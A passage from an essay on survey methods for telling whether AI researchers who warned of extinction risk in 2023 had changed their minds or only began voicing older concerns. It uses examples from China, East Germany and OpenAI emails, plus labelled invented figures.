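| Consistently less supportive | 37% | 6% |
| Supportive on the most direct question, critical on others | none found | 29% |

The share of supporters hardly changed. The critics seem to have split into a few who still answered frankly and many who did not, as one would expect if the purge mainly changed what people dared to say. Jiang and Yang may also be right that actual support fell, because the critics could have become more critical without growing in number. Baik and Shen did find that the inconsistent group had especially negative views of the courts' relationship with the government.

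The purge made criticism riskier, whereas in 2023 it became easier for AI researchers to voice their worries. Jiang and Yang's 2015 draft of *Lying or Believing?* has a closer parallel. Between two later national surveys, taken a year apart, Shanghai residents' reported trust in the central government and the Party fell sharply. Jiang and Yang think people had become less afraid to admit their discontent as the political atmosphere relaxed. But the residents' actual trust may also have fallen further that year, and two surveys of reported trust cannot rule this out.

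A study of AI researchers could have avoided that difficulty. In early 2022, someone could have asked a large group to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, telling a randomly chosen half that their answers were anonymous and the other half that their answers would be published under their names. Repeating the survey in mid-2023 would have given four averages in total, which might have looked like these invented figures.

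| What happened | Anonymous, 2022 | Named, 2022 | Anonymous, 2023 | Named, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers changed their minds | 4% | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Researchers voiced an older concern | 12% | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Some of each | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% |

The public sees only the named answers, which are the same in every row. The rows differ only in the anonymous answers from 2022.

### Young East Germans before 1989

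Such answers do exist for one of the revolutions Timur Kuran set out to explain. *Now out of Never* cites tables from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, which had surveyed young East Germans since the 1960s. The surveys were anonymous, and the government kept the political results secret until the autumn of 1989.

The institute asked how strongly they identified with Marxism-Leninism, the official ideology.

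| Date | Apprentices who identified strongly | Students who identified strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 46% | 61% |
| 1979 | 33% | 57% |
| 1985 (men only) | 14% | no figure |
| 1988 | 13% | no figure |
| May 1989 | 9% | 35% |
| October 1989 | 6% | no figure |

Private opinion among apprentices had therefore shifted long before the demonstrations. The change took more than a decade, and most of the apprentices who had ever believed in the system's ideology had stopped doing so by 1985. Their public behaviour changed over a few months, so someone who saw only the demonstrations might have thought that the young had suddenly turned against the system.

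The students remained more loyal than young workers, and the institute found that their views came close to the workers' only in 1988 and 1989. So even within one generation, some people in 1989 were expressing disillusionment they had felt for years, while others had only recently become disillusioned.

The institute's director, Walter Friedrich, had warned the senior party official Egon Krenz in a memo of November 1988, *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR*. Friedrich (1988) wrote that socialist values were losing their attraction and that people now had a totally different mentality from ten or twenty years before. He also wrote that young people would certainly leave the official youth organisation "en masse" if leaving had no consequences. He was describing both a change of belief and a habit of concealment. He expected people to distance themselves further over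 the next one to three years unless the Party changed course.

The samples were not representative of all young East Germans, and each survey had different respondents. Förster (2006), in *Warum viele junge Ostdeutsche den Kapitalismus wieder loswerden wollen* ("Why many young East Germans want to be rid of capitalism again"), reports on a separate study that began surveying one group of people in 1987, when they were about 14, and was still surveying them when they were 32. It therefore recorded their views before and after the revolution.

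Whether someone changed their mind or only started to speak depends on the starting date. The typical East German apprentice who lost faith between 1975 and 1988 and marched in 1989 had changed their mind if we measure from 1975, but had only started to speak if we measure from 1988. For an AI researcher who became worried in 2019 and spoke in 2023, a comparison starting in 2022 would likewise miss the change of mind.

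Some AI researchers may well have followed the apprentices' path, because strong support for safety research grew mostly before ChatGPT. But estimates of the danger did not rise with that support, so researchers may have come to take the problem more seriously without thinking disaster was more likely.

### Hiding an answer inside a count

People may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially if they answer online. A *list experiment* protects them better because nobody learns what any one person thinks about the sensitive subject.

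Suppose pollsters show 500 AI researchers three harmless statements, such as "I prefer teaching to research", and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another 500, chosen at random, see the same three statements and a fourth: "I think AI could well cause human extinction." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.6, the difference must come from the fourth statement, so about 20% of researchers agree with it. If only 5% agree when asked under their own names, about 15% are concealing their view.

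List experiments can reveal opinions that many people hide when asked directly. In two online surveys in China in 2020, about 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but list experiments in the same surveys put his support at 65% to 70%. Only 8% of those who would not protest against the government said directly that fear was the reason, but the list experiments suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of respondents from protesting. The gap has been smaller in Russia, where list experiments have put support for Vladimir Putin about seven percentage points lower than a direct question did.

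Its main drawback is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. In the invented survey, if each person's count typically differs from the average by about 0.8, the margin of error on the 20% is roughly ten points either way, compared with about two and a half for a direct question to the same thousand people. The margin for a change between two surveys using this method would be about fifteen points, so they could have missed a substantial change in researchers' beliefs between 2022 and 2023.

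A researcher who agrees with all four statements has to answer "four", which reveals their opinion on extinction. Survey designers try to avoid this by choosing harmless statements that few people would agree with together.

Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on AI researchers before 2023, and one run now could not establish what they believed then. But its fourth statement could be "By early 2022 I was seriously worried about extinction from AI but avoided saying so." Researchers who had kept building the technology could then admit this anonymously. They would have one less reason to lie, though their memories would be no more reliable.

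### Six tests for 2023

Several other observations could help to separate the two explanations.

| Test | If signatories changed their minds | If they voiced an older concern | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people's anonymous answers in early 2022 and mid-2023 | Their estimates of danger rise, or their timelines shorten | Their answers stay about the same | No public data on signatories |
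| The gap between anonymous and signed views | Small at both dates | Large in 2022, much smaller in 2023 | Partly: there are anonymous surveys but no signed answers to the same questions |
| Whether belief or speech moved first | Belief changes in the months before they sign | Belief was in place by early 2022 | For a few famous people |
| Who started to speak | Mostly those whom the new models had surprised | Mostly those who had the most to lose by speaking, once it became safer | Very little |
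| Tenured and retired researchers compared with employees | Both groups speak up more | Employees change most, if employers were the obstacle | Names and jobs are public, but nobody appears to have made the comparison |
| Private writing from before 2023 | Little sign of the later concern | Much the same concern as in 2023 | Some emails |

The tests are less clear-cut than they look in the table, because most explanations that combine new belief with old concern would produce a mixture of the two middle columns.

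### Asking the same people twice

A panel would be the most informative of these tests because the same people answer each time. *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism* (Pan and Xu, 2025) used a panel to find out whether people in China have stable political opinions, which earlier studies couldn't show because they had questioned each person only once.

Panels, which survey the same people more than once, can lose many respondents. One team surveyed 1,438 people in Chinese cities in 2018 and got answers from only 25% of them two months later. With a different survey company, the team reached 55% of another group after a month. It reached over 80% of a group of nearly a thousand students, recruited through universities and student networks, after a year. If the AI researchers who had become most worried about AI were also the most willing to answer a second time, a panel with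 many dropouts would exaggerate the change in opinion.

People also answer inconsistently when their views have not changed. Pan and Xu therefore asked up to 14 questions on each subject and averaged the answers. On political freedom, the correlation between a person's answers a month apart was about 0.67 with seven questions and about 0.75 with all 14. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If a panel survey asked AI researchers only one question about extinction, their answers would vary a lot at random.

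That variation could easily look like a change of mind. Suppose an analyst selects the researchers who wrote 0% in 2022 and finds that they average 3% in 2023. Some of them will have written 0% in a careless moment when they would normally have written 3%, so the group's average would have risen even without ChatGPT. The analyst should instead compare everyone who later signed with similar researchers who did not, and see whether the signatories' answers rose more.

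The correlation between researchers' 2022 and 2023 estimates could be high even if they had changed their minds. If every estimate doubled, the correlation would be perfect, so the analyst would have to compare the estimates themselves.

AI Impacts may still be able to assemble a small panel for 2023. It chose its respondents from researchers who had published at leading conferences, and many of them publish there every year, so some people probably answered in both 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts can still match their answers, with their permission, it could report how individuals changed. Only a few of them would have signed either statement, but the panel would be better evidence than anyone's recollections.

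### The gap between private and public concern

Without an experiment that compares named and anonymous answers, the closest substitute is to compare the anonymous surveys with the list of signatures. The result is unexpectedly hard to reconcile with the release explanation.

In October 2023, 38% of those who answered AI Impacts' question gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The survey went to 18,459 working addresses, so if the people who replied were typical, about 7,000 of the researchers contacted held that view. About 350 people had signed the May statement when it came out, and some of them were not AI researchers. So even if speaking had become much easier, at most one in twenty of the researchers with this level of private concern had signed it by then.

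One reason more of these researchers didn't sign is that the Center for AI Safety cannot have asked most of them. Others may have disliked the wording, or thought that a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future was no reason to sign anything. The figures show that private concern, as the survey measured it, is a poor predictor of who signs, not that thousands of researchers were still hiding their fears. This makes it harder to infer that researchers were hiding their concern in 2022 just because few were speaking then.

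### Who spoke up, and when

In Shanghai, the gap between expressed and actual support grew most among the wealthy, the college-educated, daily internet users and public employees. Jiang and Yang had expected this, because a person hides an opinion only if they have come to disagree with the official line and have something to lose. Private-sector employees turned against the government even more than public employees did, but their expressed support did not rise.

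The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. If they had been hiding their concern, the biggest change in 2023 should have come from those who understood the arguments and had been most afraid to repeat them, as long as speaking had become safer for them. Engineers at the leading AI companies fit that description in May 2023, once their own chief executives had signed. If the new models had instead changed researchers' minds, the biggest change should have come from those who had most underestimated the models, wherever they worked.

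The researchers whom GPT-4 surprised most were probably not a random sample of the field. Many language specialists found that a single model could do what they had spent years working on, and they also had grants, reputations and job prospects at stake. If they signed in unusually large numbers, either explanation could account for it.

OpenAI's staff make a better test, because anyone there who was alarmed by GPT-4 should already have been worried in autumn 2022. Those who signed only in May 2023 must have been waiting for something else, such as a suitable statement or their employer's approval. The delay would show that something had kept them from speaking sooner, but not that their concern was old, because a worry that began in September 2022 would still have been new.

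If fear of employers was the main obstacle, tenured professors should have spoken earlier than company employees, because speaking put little of their income at risk. Most of the worried professors should have spoken in 2021, leaving fewer to come forward in 2023. Instead, many professors signed the May statement. This counts against the idea that signatories had mainly feared for their jobs, but not against the idea that they had thought nobody would listen.

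An analyst would need to know what the signers had said about AI before they signed, not just how many of them were professors. Suppose 60 professors and 60 company researchers signed, and 50 of the professors but only 5 of the company researchers had already warned about AI in public. In that case, it would be the company researchers who had changed their minds. The analyst would also need to know how many people in each group were invited to sign, which the Center for AI Safety has not published.

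Retired researchers offer a cleaner comparison because they have no employer to offend and usually see new models when the public does. If those who had never mentioned extinction became much more likely to do so in 2023, fear for their careers could not explain it. Their reasons would still matter, since a retired researcher might, like Andrew Barto, have signed mainly because companies had released unpredictable systems to the public.

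It can also be hard to tell whether a single person's belief came before or after they spoke out. Bengio, for instance, seems to have formed part of his belief after he first signed a warning. Signing may lead people to read more about the danger, or to feel that they should live up to their signature.

### What people wrote in private

Private documents from before 2023 avoid the problem of memory because nobody can revise them to suit later events. Friedrich's memo is similarly valuable because he wrote it a year before the Berlin Wall fell.

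But people also write private documents with a reader in mind. Friedrich was trying to persuade a powerful official to allow more openness, so he had a reason to stress how discontented the young were. He was also careful to present himself as a loyal socialist who wanted to improve the system. The memo is strong evidence of what his institute had found and weaker evidence of what he thought of the regime.

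The best-known private documents about AI are emails among OpenAI's founders from the years around its creation, which became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman had warned about superhuman AI on his blog three months earlier, so the email shows that his private and public views were similar.

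Ilya Sutskever's emails are more interesting, because he was a leading researcher and signed the May statement. In January 2016, discussing an article about a sudden leap in AI's abilities, he wrote that publishing everything could make it easier for someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. So he took this kind of danger seriously enough to plan for it more than seven years before he signed. But he was partly describing the article's argument, and he didn't indicate how likely he thought the danger was.

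In a later email, from September 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on advanced AI, and objected to an arrangement that might give Musk too much control. Someone can fear such a dictatorship without believing that AI might kill everyone, though a reader could easily mistake one worry for the other.

The emails of OpenAI's founders are also weak evidence about the field as a whole. The founders created the organisation partly because they thought advanced AI could be dangerous, so concern in their emails is unsurprising. Each side in the dispute also had reasons to publish emails that helped its case. Emails that ordinary researchers working on language wrote in 2021 would be better evidence about the typical signatory, but lawsuits have made few of those public.

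A researcher who never mentioned extinction in such emails may not have feared it, or may have talked about it only in person. An email to a trusted friend dismissing the danger would be much better evidence that the researcher later changed their mind.

### Combining two results

None of these tests is likely to be decisive, so answering the question requires combining several uncertain results. The usual tool is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a result if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

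In one of her histories, Clara, the invented translation researcher, raised her credence in an AI catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.10 between 2022 and 2023. In the other, it was 0.10 all along. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking the two histories equally likely, then learns two things.

An anonymous survey turns up from the summer of 2022 in which Clara put the chance of catastrophe below 5%. If she thought at the time that the chance was 1%, there was perhaps a 90% chance that she would answer this way. If she thought it was 10%, there was perhaps a 30% chance, since people fill in forms carelessly. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3 in favour of a change of mind.

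The outsider then finds a forecast from 2021 in which Clara wrote that something GPT-4 can now do was fifteen years away. Suppose the chance of such a forecast was 60% if she later changed her mind and 30% if she didn't, for a ratio of 2. As long as neither result makes the other more or less likely within each history, the outsider can multiply the ratios:

3 × 2 = 6.

The odds are now 6 to 1 that she changed her mind, or about 86%. Neither result would have justified that much confidence alone.

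Suppose a newspaper interviews Clara, and she says that GPT-4 changed her mind. The outsider gives this a ratio of only 2, because people sometimes misremember their past or make it sound neater than it was. That raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. A week later, she tells the same story on a podcast. If the outsider multiplies by 2 again, the odds become 24 to 1, or 96%.

That last step is a mistake. Once Clara has told the story in a newspaper, she will very probably repeat it on the podcast whether or not it is true. If the chance that she repeats it is 95% in either history, the second interview has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds should stay at 12 to 1. The general rule for two results, A and B, is

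ratio for both = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known.

Much of the evidence about 2023 overlaps in this way. Geoffrey Hinton's many interviews are one person's account of one change of mind. The two AI Impacts forecasts that moved earlier, for HLMI and for FAOL, came from the same pair of surveys, so a difference between the surveys in who chose to reply could have affected both. Bengio's account overlaps less with Hinton's, so it adds some evidence, though less than if Bengio had changed his mind in 2019.

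The likelihood ratio also compares only the explanations someone has thought to include. Clara's low answer in 2022 fits a change of mind better than an old concern, but it fits a third explanation just as well, in which she still thought the chance was 0.01 in May 2023 and signed because she was worried about fraud, as Joseph did. The outsider would need a confidential answer she gave after signing to rule that out.

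### A second chance to look

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. So did many well-known people who had signed neither of the 2023 documents, including Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

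AI researchers who signed for the first time in 2025 would be more informative than the celebrities. By then, famous scientists had been warning about extinction for more than two years, so a researcher had little reason to expect that signing would shock colleagues. If 2023 had mainly let worried people speak, most of those willing to speak should have done so already. A large group of first-time signers would therefore suggest that researchers were still becoming more worried.

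Nobody appears to have counted these newcomers systematically. Counting them would not be hard, because all three lists are public, but the statements called for different things. A researcher might have refused to sign in 2023 because a six-month pause seemed pointless, then signed in 2025 because a ban seemed clearer. Hinton declined to sign the March letter because he thought a pause had no chance, yet he later signed the call for a ban. He had been afraid of advanced AI since at least the spring of 2023, so signing in 2025 cannot have required a new fear. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement but not the 2025 one. This is poor evidence that they had become less worried, since a ban would have stopped work their companies were doing.

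The Forecasting Research Institute's panels can show whether individuals changed their minds, but only during the periods they cover. In its spring 2023 debate, none of the worried participants raised their estimates of the danger, but the participants already had firm views. The institute's larger expert panel began only in 2025, too late to record whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 changed anyone's beliefs.

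The panel's published averages also don't show how many experts changed their minds, which matters most here. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 points. That could mean that 20 in every 100 experts raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same, or that 60 raised theirs by a point and the other 40 lowered theirs by a point. Because the panel questions the same experts again, the institute could report which of these is closer to the truth.

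The panel would be most useful if some of its members signed another public warning. The institute would already have their confidential estimates from before anyone asked them to sign, and it could collect new ones afterwards. With their consent, it could match the estimates to their signatures. It could also ask all members in every round whether they had avoided stating their views in public, and why, which none of the surveys before ChatGPT did.
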